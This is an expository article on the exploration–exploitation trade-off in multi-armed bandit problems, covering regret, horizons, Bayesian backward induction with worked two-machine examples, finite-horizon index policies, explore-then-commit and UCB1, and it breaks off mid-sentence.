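# Exploration and exploitation with a limited or unlimited number of trials

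## The bandit problem and what a horizon is

An agent faces the exploration–exploitation trade-off when it can learn how good its actions are only by taking them, and the rewards it collects while learning count towards its total. Exploring means choosing an action for the information it will give, while exploiting means choosing the action that looks best given what the agent already knows. The two compete because the agent takes only one action at a time and sees only that action's reward. Information is worth more when the agent has many choices left in which to use it, so the right amount of exploration depends on how long the run is or, if the run has no end, on how the agent values rewards far in the future.

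The multi-armed bandit problem is the simplest setting in which the trade-off appears. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, introduce it with the example of a doctor who has several treatments for one symptom and no idea how well any of them works. She treats patients one after another, sees whether each recovers, and wants to heal as many as she can. She would learn most from a long, even comparison of the treatments, but many patients would receive the worse ones while it lasted. Settling on whichever treatment did well with the first few patients would shorten the comparison, but so few results can be misleading. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the problem's name to an imaginary slot machine with several arms. An ordinary slot machine has one arm and is called a "bandit" because it takes gamblers'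 money. They considered clinical trials "a more worthy setting" for the problem.

### Arms, trials and regret

A bandit problem has K arms, which are the available actions. Each arm $a$ gives rewards from its own probability distribution, with a mean $\mu_a$ that the agent does not know. On each trial $t$, the agent picks an arm $A_t$ and receives a reward $X_t$. In most of the classical examples, the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the mean is the probability of success. A policy is a rule that uses the record of all past choices and rewards to choose the next arm. The distributions stay the same whatever the agent does, so a poor choice loses some reward on that trial but does not reduce the rewards the arms offer later.

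The horizon $T$ is the number of trials the agent will have. The agent wants the largest expected total reward over those trials, and the usual yardstick is regret: the expected reward it loses, over the run, compared with always choosing the best arm. Writing $\mu^*$ for the highest of the means,

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t\right].$$

The first term is what someone who knew the best arm from the start would expect to collect. No policy can alter it, so minimising regret and maximising expected reward come to the same thing. Kaufmann and Garivier also write regret as a sum over the arms,

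$$R(T) = \sum_{a} (\mu^* - \mu_a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the agent chooses arm $a$. Suppose two arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and a policy chooses the worse one 20 times in 100 trials on average. Its regret is 20 × 0.3 = 6. Luck does not come into it: a run of failures on the better arm lowers the agent's takings and adds nothing to its regret.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, worked with the same quantity per trial and described it as a loss due to ignorance. His example has two coins of unknown bias and pays one dollar for each head. An agent that picks a coin at random and keeps to it can lose 50 cents per toss on average, if one coin always lands heads and the other never does. A better rule keeps the coin after a head and switches after a tail. In a long run its average loss is at most about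 17.2 cents per toss, and the loss is largest when one coin never lands heads and the other does 58.6% of the time. With an unfavourable pair of coins, the total regret of either rule still grows in proportion to the number of tosses, because neither uses the accumulating record.

Robbins stressed that his problem has no final decision at the end. This distinguishes it from best-arm identification, which Kaufmann and Garivier treat separately. For example, a company may test two versions of its website for a while and then show the winner to a much larger audience. The company wants a short test and a small chance of picking the wrong version, and profit lost during the test is not part of the objective. In a bandit problem with a fixed horizon and no discounting, by contrast, the reward on the first trial counts as much as the reward on the last.

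Several disciplines arrived at the problem independently, and each has its own vocabulary. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, a survey of the field, lists patients and treatments, impressions and advertisements, jobs and servers, and vehicles and roads. The word "trial" can cause confusion because in medicine it means the whole study, whereas in bandit problems it means a single choice, so a clinical trial with 200 patients contains 200 bandit trials.

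### One known machine and one unknown

Suppose an agent can play two machines, each of which pays either 1 or 0. The agent knows that machine A pays 1 with probability 0.6, but it does not know machine B's probability $p$ of paying 1. Before seeing any data, it considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. These initial probabilities are called its prior, which in this case is a uniform distribution. The prior has a mean of 0.5, so the expected reward on the first trial is 0.5 from B and 0.6 from A.

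Once the agent has tried B, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, its probabilities in the light of the data. A success is more probable when $p$ is high, so the agent multiplies the flat prior density by $p$ and rescales it to get the density $2p$. The mean of this posterior is

$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 2p\,dp = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

After a failure the density is $2(1-p)$ and the mean is 1/3. In general, after $s$ successes and $f$ failures the posterior is what statisticians call a Beta distribution, with mean

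$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

Two successes in a row give a posterior mean of 3/4, one success and one failure bring the mean back to 1/2, and nine successes in ten tries give 10/12, or about 0.83. The posterior mean is also the probability the agent assigns to success on its next try of B.

Before the first try, the two outcomes are equally probable, so the agent's estimate for B is equally likely to move to 2/3 or 1/3. The average of these is 0.5, the same as the starting estimate. Trying B helps because the agent can act on the result. It can stay with B if the estimate rises to 2/3, which beats A, and go back to A if the estimate falls to 1/3, having lost very little.

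A purely greedy agent, which always chooses the arm with the highest current mean, never tries B. On the first trial it compares 0.6 with 0.5 and picks A. The result gives no information about B, so the agent faces the same comparison and picks A on every later trial, however many there are. Yet under its own prior, there is a 40% chance that B is the better machine. If $p$ is 0.9, the greedy agent's regret is 0.3 per trial, or 30 over 100 trials.

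Its regret averaged over the prior is

$$\int_{0.6}^{1} (p - 0.6)\,dp = 0.08$$

per trial, which makes 8 over 100 trials and 80 over 1,000. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses the name Bayesian regret for this kind of average. The 0.08 is also a ceiling on what knowledge of B can be worth on any one later trial, since even an agent that knew $p$ exactly would expect only 0.68 per trial against the greedy agent's 0.6. A first try of B costs 0.1 in expected reward. One further trial therefore cannot repay it, however much the try reveals, and whether a longer run can is a matter of calculation.

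A greedy agent can fail in a second way when its initial estimate for the unknown machine is higher than the known machine's payout. If A paid only 0.4, the agent would begin with B, but a single failure would lower its estimate for B to 1/3 and it would switch to A permanently. The probability that B is better than A would still be 0.36. The agent soon discovers when it has overrated an arm because it keeps choosing that arm, but when it underrates one, it stops gathering the data that could correct the estimate.

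The greedy agent ignores later trials. A Bayes-optimal policy is the policy with the highest expected total reward under a given prior, horizon and discounting (the weights, if any, that make later rewards count for less). It chooses the option with the highest sum of expected immediate reward and expected reward from later trials, taking into account how the result will affect later choices, so it needs no separate bonus for exploration. For the two machines, the choice depends only on the number of successes on B, the number of failures on B, and the remaining horizon, which is the number of trials still to come. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin solved this version, with one known arm, in 1956. If both machines were unknown, the agent would have to track successes and failures on each machine as well as the remaining horizon, which is how Jacko sets up the general two-armed problem.

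Which rule is optimal depends on the prior. An agent certain from the start that $p$ is below 0.6 would be right, by its own probabilities, never to try B. Robbins used no prior. He asked which rule has the smallest worst-case loss over all pairs of coins, but he did not know the answer, and such a rule is not guaranteed to do best on average.

### What the horizon counts

A horizon is a number of trials, not a length of time. Jacko notes that without discounting, only the order in which patients arrive matters, so a study of 100 patients poses the same problem whether it takes a month or ten years.

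The horizon is the number of trials, which can differ from the length of an episode. In reinforcement learning, the wider study of agents that learn from reward, an agent often acts in episodes that each contain many moves, such as games of chess. If the agent is choosing among openings and only the result of the game counts, then one game is one trial, whether it lasts 20 moves or 80. An agent with a single game to play therefore has a horizon of 1 for that choice. Kaufmann and Garivier describe the bandit as a decision process with a single state, meaning that only what the agent has learnt carries over from one choice to the next.

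Researchers who measure AI systems use "time horizon" for another quantity, the length of task that a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system that can finish a ten-hour task may get one attempt at such a task or a thousand, and how much it should experiment depends on the number of attempts.

With the unit settled, there are four cases, and the agent's objective differs from one to the next.

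In the simplest case, the agent knows a finite horizon $T$ in advance. Berry (1972), in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, studied this case with two unknown arms and $n$ selections, where the goal is to maximize the expected number of successes. The remaining horizon shrinks by one with every trial, so the best choice after a given record of successes and failures can depend on how many trials are left. On the last trial, the greedy choice is best because there are no later trials in which to use new information.

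The number of trials can also be finite but unknown. Robbins pointed out that $n$ may be a random variable, which may or may not depend on what the agent observes. In his example of dependence, a player pays a fixed fee for each toss and can stop once it seems pretty certain that neither coin is worth the fee. In medicine, outside events can also end the trials. Jacko notes that a design may have to account for the chance of an unplanned stop over safety concerns. If the agent has probabilities for the stopping time, it can average over the possible times. Otherwise it may want an anytime policy, which does not need the horizon as an input and has a guarantee at every stopping time.

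A run without end makes the plain sum of rewards useless as a goal, and discounting is the standard repair. The agent picks a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} X_t\right],$$

so that each further step into the future multiplies the weight of a reward by $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, playing machine A for ever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. The first 459 trials carry 99% of all the weight, and the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps after which rewards hardly affect the total, is therefore some hundreds of trials, although the run never stops. There is also no countdown. At trial 1,000 the future has the same shape as it had at trial 1, and only the agent's knowledge has changed.

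Without discounting, rewards of 0.6 per trial and 0.9 per trial both add up to infinity over an endless run of trials. The long-run average reward distinguishes them, and Robbins constructed a rule whose average approaches that of the better arm for any two arms with finite means. But what happens in any finite stretch of trials, even the first million, doesn't affect this average, so a great many policies achieve the best possible value. The theory gives no single answer to whether there is a good way to choose among them.

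### Where the problem came from

In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), Thompson wrote that there could be no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide action before more could be collected. Jacko credits him with the first statement of the two-armed problem. According to the mathematician Peter Whittle, Allied analysts spent so much effort on it during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". Robbins posed the problem again in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, and saw it as an example of the general question of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". In 1956 Bradt, Johnson and Karlin introduced the name "two-armed bandit", at first for a puzzle in which the player knows the two payout probabilities but not which arm has which. In the same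 year Richard Bellman, who called it the "two-machine problem", applied dynamic programming, which gives the exact Bayesian answer in principle but usually takes too much computation. John Gittins showed in 1979 that with geometric discounting over an endless run, the best policy is to compute a number for each arm separately and play the arm with the highest. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the regret of any rule that does well on every bandit must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. Jacko sorts the later literature into three schools by the kind of run they study: Berry's works mainly with finite horizons, Gittins's with discounted endless runs, and Robbins's with long-run averages. The first two balance learning against earning, and the horizon or discount factor determines the balance. Robbins's school puts identifying the better arm with certainty ahead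 of limiting the earnings lost along the way.

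## Solving the problem when the number of trials is known

An agent that knows its horizon can find the Bayes-optimal policy by working backward from the last trial, where the greedy choice is best. For every possible record of earlier trials, the agent works out its last choice and the reward it would expect. It can then use these expected rewards to compare the arms on the trial before, and so on back to the first. This procedure is called backward induction, and Bellman's dynamic programming uses it to solve the problem.

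### Working back from the last trial

The agent's prospects depend on its posterior and on the number of trials left. A success followed by a failure leaves the same posterior as a failure followed by a success, so the agent can treat the posterior as the state of the problem and ignore the order of events. Write $V(b,n)$ for the highest expected total reward from $n$ remaining trials when the posterior is $b$. Then $V(b,0)=0$ and

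$$V(b,n)=\max_a\left\{\bar\mu_a(b)+\mathbb{E}\left[V(b',n-1)\right]\right\},$$

where $\bar\mu_a(b)$ is the posterior mean of arm $a$ and $b'$ is the posterior once the agent has seen the result of playing it. The first term is the reward the agent expects at once. The second is the best it can expect afterwards, averaged over the possible results.

In the example of the two machines, where A pays with probability 0.6, the state is B's record of $s$ successes and $f$ failures. With $q=(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ as B's posterior mean, the recursion becomes

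$$V(s,f,n)=\max\left\{0.6\,n,\;\; q\left[1+V(s+1,f,n-1)\right]+(1-q)\,V(s,f+1,n-1)\right\}.$$

The entry for A is $0.6\,n$ because an agent that prefers A now may as well keep playing it. Playing A gives no information, and without discounting it does not matter when the agent collects a reward. The agent can therefore do all its exploring at the start, since any plan with A first and B later has the same expected total as a plan with B first and A later.

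### The two machines over one to four trials

With one trial, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.6, so the agent plays A.

With two trials, suppose the agent tries B first. If B succeeds, the agent has collected 1 and its estimate for B is 2/3, so it stays with B and expects 0.667 from the last trial. If B fails, the agent goes back to A and expects 0.6. The expected total is

$$\tfrac12(1+0.667)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.133,$$

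which is less than the 1.2 it would get from playing A twice.

With three trials, the agent first needs the value of having two trials left after one success. If it plays B again, there is a 2/3 chance of another success, which would raise the estimate for the last trial to 3/4. Otherwise the record is one success and one failure, the estimate is back at 1/2, and the agent plays A. That makes 2/3 × 1.75 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367, against 1.2 from A. After a failure on the first trial, a second try of B would bring the expected total for the last two trials to 0.933, so the agent plays A for 1.2. Trying B first is therefore worth

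$$\tfrac12(1+1.367)+\tfrac12(1.2)=1.783,$$

still slightly short of 1.8.

With four trials, the agent that succeeds on the first has three left. A second success, again with probability 2/3, leaves it with two trials worth 1.5 together. A failure sends it back to A for 1.2. The three trials are worth 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067, and so the whole run is worth

$$\tfrac12(1+2.067)+\tfrac12(1.8)=2.433,$$

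against 2.4 from A. Four trials is the shortest run in which it pays to explore.

The same recursion gives the values for longer runs:

| Trials in the run | B first, then the best choices | A throughout | Reward given up on the first trial | Expected gain on later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.783 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.133 |
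| 5 | 3.087 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.187 |
| 10 | 6.369 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.469 |

The last column shows the value of the information gained from a first try of B. Getting that information always means giving up 0.1 in expected immediate reward, but its value depends on how many later trials can use it. The value is zero with one trial left and rises with each extra trial. An agent near the end of its run is in the same position as an agent with a short run, so it should stop giving up reward for information that would have been worth getting earlier.

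Part of the value of trying B comes from what the agent may learn on later trials. Jacko describes an approximate rule, the knowledge gradient, which assumes that the agent will learn nothing after the present choice and will then settle on one arm for good. In the example, such an agent expects 0.5 from trying B and then 0.633 on each later trial, the average of 2/3 and 0.6. Over four trials this totals 2.4, the same as choosing A every time. Trying B first is actually worth 0.033 more, because the agent can go back to A if B succeeds at first and then fails.

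Under the optimal policy, the agent also has a fair chance of ending up on the wrong machine. In a run of four trials, or even ten, it abandons B for good if the first try fails, even though there is still a 16% chance that B is better. Finding out would lose more reward than the agent could expect to recover in the remaining trials.

### How the prior changes the answer

The figure of four trials depends on the uniform prior. Other priors with the same mean of 0.5 give very different answers, because the spread around the mean matters more here than the mean itself. If the agent believes that B either always pays or never pays, with equal probability, one try reveals which. Exploring is then worthwhile with only two trials, because the agent expects 1.3 from trying B first and 1.2 from staying with A. If the agent is certain that B pays exactly half the time, exploring is never worthwhile.

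After one success and one failure, the estimate for B is back at 0.5, where it started, but extreme values of $p$ have become less likely. Another try of B is now worthwhile only if at least seven trials remain. With seven left, trying B first is worth 4.217, while playing A throughout is worth 4.2. With four left, the agent would have explored an untried machine, but it should not try B again. An agent that started with this more concentrated posterior as its prior would also need at least seven trials to make exploring B worthwhile.

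Backward induction does not protect against a badly wrong prior, and the error can last because an agent that underrates an arm stops collecting data on it. Lattimore points out that a prior chosen to give unusually low regret when one arm is best must lead to significantly higher regret when another arm is best.

### What can be computed

The problem is solvable in principle because there are finitely many arms, trials and possible records of successes and failures. At each step the recursion compares a finite number of values, one of which is the largest, so an optimal policy always exists. It does not need to randomise because, as Jacko notes, a random mixture of two actions is optimal only when both actions are. For two unknown arms, though, nobody has found a formula for the policy, so it can only be computed numerically. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential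 resource allocation*, describes the Bayesian solution as "exact—yet often intractable".

Treating the posterior as the state already saves an enormous amount of work. Two arms with two possible results each give $4^{100}$ different histories over 100 trials, a number with 61 digits. But the agent needs only four counts, the successes and failures on each arm, and the number of possible records over a run of $T$ trials is

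$$\binom{T+4}{4}=\frac{(T+4)(T+3)(T+2)(T+1)}{24}.$$

For 100 trials and two unknown arms, this number is about 4.6 million. It would be 5,151 with one unknown arm and 1.7 billion with three, because each further arm adds two counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, puts the general growth on the order of the number of trials raised to twice the number of arms, and calls the calculation intractable for that reason.

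Whether the exact solution takes too much computation depends on whether the number of arms or the number of trials is large. With two arms, researchers have solved far longer runs than much of the literature suggests. *BinaryBandit* (Jacko, 2019), a paper on Jacko's software package for this problem, lists the run lengths reported in earlier work. Steck reached 25 trials in 1964 on a UNIVAC 1105 with 54 kB of memory, in a version with discounting, and Berry reached 100 in 1978. Most later papers stopped at around 100, and some described anything beyond about 200 as intractable. Jacko's program solves a run of 1,000 trials in a few minutes on a standard desktop or laptop, 2,000 in a few hours and 4,000 in a few days. With 32 GB of memory, it could solve runs of up to 4,440 trials.

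The gain comes mostly from careful use of memory. A naive program stores a value for every combination of the trial number and the four counts, but most of these combinations can never occur. Jacko's program stores values only for those that can. As it steps back through the trials, it writes each new value over one no longer needed. At the end it has the best first choice and the value of the whole run, but it has discarded the choices for later trials. Keeping the complete policy requires storing an action for every possible combination, which limits the program to 1,440 trials with the same memory.

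The largest number of trials that can be solved exactly falls quickly as arms are added. With two arms, Jacko's stored values fill about 32 GB at 3,720 trials. The same number of values would cover about 250 trials with three arms and 17 with ten. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) had already called the exact solution intractable for three treatments in a discounted problem that they truncated at 100 trials or more. Faster computers have raised these limits, but the amount of computation still grows just as steeply with the number of arms.

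In *Continuous-in-time Limit for Bayesian Bandits*, Zhu, Izzo and Ying (2022) show that the recursion for a suitably rescaled problem approaches a differential equation in continuous time as the number of trials grows. They solve the equation explicitly for several common bandit problems and give numerical methods for others. The resulting policy is only approximately Bayes-optimal, but finding it takes no more computation for a long run than for a short one.

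### A separate number for each arm

The problem would be much easier to solve if the agent could assess each arm separately. An index policy does this by computing one number per arm and playing the arm with the highest. For a known horizon, the natural index comes from an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone observes a process and chooses when to stop.

Suppose the agent must pay a fixed price each time it plays an arm. It must play at least once, after which it can stop at any time, and it must stop when the run ends. The index is the highest price at which the agent can expect to break even. Because the agent can stop if its estimate of the arm falls and continue if the estimate stays high, the index is at least as high as the arm's current mean.

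With up to four trials available, the best stopping rule for the untried machine B is to play until the first failure. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the first $k$ tries all succeed is $1/(k+1)$. With four trials, the expected number of plays is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14=2.083$, and the expected number of successes is $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15=1.283$. B's index, the break-even price per play, is the ratio 1.283/2.083 = 0.616. The same calculation gives 0.591 with three trials, 0.556 with two, and the mean of 0.5 with one. Machine A's index is 0.6 for any horizon because its payout is known. B's index is therefore above A's with four trials left and below it with three, which agrees with backward induction.

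Lattimore studied this index for arms whose rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The agent's posterior for an arm's true mean $\mu$ is then also normal, with some mean $\nu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ trials left, the index is

$$\gamma(\nu,\sigma^2,n)=\max\left\{\gamma:\ \sup_{1\le\tau\le n}\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu-\gamma)\,\tau\right]\ge 0\right\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the price per play and $\tau$ is the number of plays before the agent stops. The agent's decision to stop can depend only on the results it has seen so far. The product $(\mu-\gamma)\tau$ is the net gain over those plays. A good stopping rule makes $\tau$ large when $\mu$ is high and small when $\mu$ is low, so the expected gain can be zero or more even when the price is above $\nu$.

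There is no simple formula for the index, but Lattimore proved bounds on it from both sides. He writes it as the posterior mean plus a bonus,

$$\gamma=\nu+\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log\beta},$$

and shows that, with natural logarithms and a constant $c>0$,

$$c\,\min\left\{\frac{n}{(\log n)^{3/2}},\ \frac{n\sigma^2}{(\log n\sigma^2)^{1/2}}\right\}\le\beta\le\frac{n}{(\log n)^{3/2}},$$

where any logarithm below 1 counts as 1. For a fixed posterior variance and many trials left, $\beta$ is therefore of order $n/(\log n)^{3/2}$. The bonus grows with the agent's uncertainty about the arm and, much more slowly, with the number of trials left. The power 3/2 may look arbitrary, but Lattimore's regret analysis needs it: a higher power would give too small a bonus, and regret would grow faster than the logarithm of the horizon.

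The other term in the lower bound matters for an arm that the agent has already played many times. With a flat prior, $\sigma^2$ is 1 divided by the number of plays so far, so $n\sigma^2$ is the ratio of trials left to plays so far. If the agent has 100 observations of an arm and only 100 trials left, it can gain little from exploring that arm further.

As the end approaches, the index falls to the posterior mean, because the agent has fewer trials left in which to act on a good result. With one trial left, the stopping time can only be 1, so the agent has no choice about when to stop, and the break-even price is the reward it expects from that trial. With two trials left, it can choose after the first whether to take the second, and this option raises the index slightly above the posterior mean.

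By contrast, the index used by UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard rule that does not need to know the horizon, rises slowly for any arm the agent leaves alone, because its bonus depends on the number of trials so far. With no known end to the trials, the agent has to keep allowing for the possibility that bad luck has made a good arm look poor. For example, if an agent plays an arm 100 times early in a run of 10,000 trials and never again, an approximation that Lattimore based on his lower bound gives the arm a bonus of about 0.22 on trial 1,000, 0.10 on trial 9,000 and zero on trial 9,900. The UCB bonus used in his experiments would rise from 0.37 to 0.43 over the same period.

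### Where the index policy is optimal and where it fails

Bradt, Johnson and Karlin proved that the index policy is exactly Bayes-optimal when one arm is unknown and the other is known. The agent plays the unknown arm first, if at all, and only has to decide when to switch to the known one. Each further play of the unknown arm gives up the known arm's payout, which is the fixed price in the stopping problem. The agent should therefore play the unknown arm while its index is above that payout, then switch permanently. Burnetas and Katehakis (2003) showed in *Asymptotic Bayes Analysis for the Finite-Horizon One-Armed-Bandit Problem* that the optimal policies for this problem tend to simple limits when the horizon is long, for a broad family of reward distributions.

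With two unknown arms, the alternative to playing one is another arm the agent could learn about, rather than a fixed payment, and both arms draw on the same supply of trials. Villar (2016), in *Bandit problems, learning vs. earning goals*, explains the difficulty by treating the number of trials left as part of each arm's state. An arm's state then changes even while the agent plays the other arm, because fewer trials remain. Gittins's theorem, which shows that an index policy is optimal for endless runs with geometric discounting, requires that an arm's state change only when the arm is played, so it does not apply here.

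Lattimore gives a counterexample with only two trials. Both arms have normal rewards. Arm 1 has a posterior mean of 0 and variance 1, and arm 2 has variance 1/2 and a mean that can vary. With two trials left, the bonus is 0.195 for arm 1 and 0.113 for arm 2, so the index policy starts with arm 2 whenever its mean is above about 0.082. The Bayes-optimal policy does so only when the mean is above about 0.116. If arm 2's mean is 0.1, starting with arm 2 gives an expected total of 0.318, and starting with arm 1 gives 0.335. The index policy goes wrong because it does not account for what happens to the arm it leaves out. Arm 1 is more uncertain, and if the agent does not try it now, it will have no later trial on which to use what it might have learnt.

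The loss is usually small. Lattimore compared the index policy with the exact optimum for two arms and 2,000 trials and found that their regret was almost indistinguishable. He also proved that, with a flat prior, the regret of the index policy satisfies

$$R(T)\le C\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}+\Delta_a\right),$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the best mean and the mean of arm $a$, and $C$ is a constant. This is the same order of growth as UCB achieves. The proof has to deal with the shrinking bonus, which gives a good arm less and less protection against bad luck towards the end. Lattimore shows that the policy plays near-optimal arms often enough in the first half of the run for their estimates to be reliable in the second. For two arms, the same guarantee holds for the exact Bayes-optimal policy.

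Lattimore simulated normal rewards with a known variance, the setting for which he had derived the index. The best arm had a mean of 0 and all the others had the same lower mean. He varied the gap between the two means and tried 2, 5 and 10 arms over 1,000 and 10,000 trials. The index policy had significantly lower regret than either UCB or Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with its current probability of being the best. In most cases it also had modestly lower regret than OCUCB, a version of UCB that uses the horizon. Lattimore attributes part of this advantage to the bonus falling to zero at the end.

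Lattimore's method for computing the index is practical up to about 10,000 trials, and building his table took about 17 hours on eight processor cores. For two arms with success-or-failure rewards, Jacko recommends computing the exact solution instead, up to about 1,000 trials, because the index offers little saving. It depends on three numbers (an arm's successes, its failures and the trials left), while the exact solution depends on four, and each index value takes 64 bits to store, against 2 bits for an optimal action. With more arms the index has a clear advantage, because the agent can still compute it one arm at a time.

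Villar tested a finite-horizon index in a simulated clinical trial with 80 patients and four treatments, whose success probabilities were 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Dividing the patients equally gave 36.0 successes on average, a greedy rule gave 40.9, and the index policy gave 42.7. Giving everyone the best treatment would have given 48. But the index policy put so few patients on the weaker treatments that the statistical test at the end had a power of only 0.001, compared with 0.3 under equal allocation. The test therefore almost never confirmed that the best treatment was superior, which left doctors with much weaker evidence for treating later patients. If those patients matter, a horizon of 80 is too short because it doesn't count their outcomes.

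The greedy rule's fairly good result in such a short run agrees with more recent work. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, argue that when the horizon is fixed, trying to rule out every chance of settling on a worse arm costs too much. Their rule plays each arm once and then always chooses the arm with the highest score

$$\frac{S+\alpha}{N+\beta},$$

where $S$ is the number of successes in $N$ plays. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as imaginary successes and imaginary trials. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, the score is the posterior mean under a uniform prior. Zhou and his co-authors instead require $\alpha/\beta$ to be at least as high as the best arm's success probability. Every arm then starts with a favourable score and has to disappoint the agent several times before it drops out. If $\alpha$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 5, for example, an arm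 that has only failed still scores 0.67 after one play and 0.57 after two.

They split the regret of this rule into two parts. One comes from settling permanently on a worse arm, and is proportional to the horizon and to the probability of doing so. The other comes from taking longer to abandon poor arms. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrink the first part exponentially but increase the second, so the best setting depends on the horizon. In their simulations, the calibrated rule matched or outperformed Thompson sampling and two more elaborate methods, optimistic Gittins indices and information-directed sampling. They assume in the calibration formulas that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large and the gaps between arms small, but report that the formulas remain accurate at the moderate settings in their experiments.

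## Exploration rules with and without knowledge of the horizon

Backward induction needs a prior and, with more than a few arms, an impractical amount of computation. Many researchers have instead looked for simple rules that need no beliefs about the arms. They judge such a rule by its regret on each fixed set of arms, so it has to do tolerably well whatever the true means are. Some of these rules take the horizon as an input and others do not. Comparing the two kinds shows how much an agent loses by not knowing how many trials it will have.

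### Testing first and then committing

The simplest rule for two arms, called explore-then-commit, is to try each arm $m$ times and then play the one with the higher average reward for the rest of the run. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) analyses this rule for normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and means that differ by $\Delta$.

The agent plays the worse arm $m$ times during the test. It plays that arm on all the remaining $T-2m$ trials as well if the test picks the wrong winner. After $m$ tries of each arm, the difference between the two reward totals is normal with mean $m\Delta$ and variance $2m$, so the probability of a wrong winner is $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{m/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The regret is therefore

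$$R(T)=\Delta\left[m+(T-2m)\,\Phi\!\left(-\Delta\sqrt{m/2}\right)\right].$$

The normal tail is never larger than $e^{-m\Delta^2/4}$ here, which gives a simpler bound:

$$R(T)\le m\Delta+T\Delta\,e^{-m\Delta^2/4}.$$

The first term is the cost of the test and rises with $m$. The second is the cost of committing to the wrong arm and falls with $m$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise and the regret that goes with it:

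$$m=\frac{4}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{T\Delta^2}{4},\qquad R(T)\le\frac{4}{\Delta}\left[1+\log\frac{T\Delta^2}{4}\right].$$

For a gap of 0.2, the formulas give these values:

| Trials in the run | Tries of each arm | Share of trials spent testing | Bound on regret | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 231 | 46% | 66 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 461 | 9% | 112 | 94 |
| 1,000,000 | 922 | 0.2% | 204 | 186 |

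If the run is a thousand times as long, the test should be only four times as long. Each further pair of tries lowers the bound on the probability of a wrong choice by about 1%, and these reductions compound, so a modestly longer test is enough to offset a huge increase in the loss from a wrong choice.

The simple bound overestimates the risk of error and therefore leads to too long a test. Using a more accurate calculation, Garivier and his co-authors derive a formula that gives 103, 283 and 698 tries of each arm for the same three runs. The regret falls to about 33, 73 and 158.

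Both formulas require the gap as well as the horizon, and an agent that has yet to try the arms will seldom know the gap. Suppose it has a million trials and tests each arm 922 times, the number the simple formula gives for a gap of 0.2. If the gap is actually 1, the test alone adds 922 to its regret, although 50 tries of each arm would have kept the total below 54. If the gap is 0.05, the agent has a 14% chance of picking the wrong arm after the test, and its regret is about 7,100. About 10,300 tries of each arm would have kept its regret below 600. No fixed $m$ can give logarithmic regret for every gap.

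The agent can avoid this problem by letting the data decide when the test ends. In one rule that Garivier and colleagues analyse, it alternates between the arms until the difference between their averages exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\log(T/2m)}{m}}.$$

A larger gap crosses this threshold sooner. In a run of a million trials, if the averages stay near the true means, a gap of 1 ends the test after about 38 tries of each arm, a gap of 0.2 after about 660, and a gap of 0.05 after about 6,900. The agent no longer needs to know the gap, but it still needs to know the horizon.

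### Upper confidence bounds

UCB needs neither. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a version called UCB1 for any rewards between 0 and 1. The agent first plays each arm once. On every later trial $t$, it gives each arm $a$ the score

$$\bar{x}_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has played it. It plays the arm with the highest score, records the reward and recalculates. The score is a high but still plausible value for the arm's mean. An arm can come top because it has paid well or because the agent has hardly tried it, and in the second case a few more plays shrink the bonus.

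Suppose that by trial 100 arm A has averaged 0.9 over 80 plays and arm B has averaged 0.6 over 20. Their scores are 1.24 and 1.28, so the agent plays arm B despite its lower average. If the agent had played arm A 75 times and arm B 25 times, with the same averages, the scores would be 1.25 and 1.21, and it would play arm A.

The proof that regret grows only logarithmically looks at how the agent could still choose a worse arm after many tries of it. Either the best arm's average is too low by more than its bonus, or the worse arm's average is too high by more than its bonus, or the worse arm's bonus is still more than half the gap. For given numbers of plays, the first two events each have a probability of at most $t^{-4}$, which is so small that together they add only a constant to the expected number of mistakes, even over an endless run. The third is impossible once the agent has played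 the arm $8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ times. The result is

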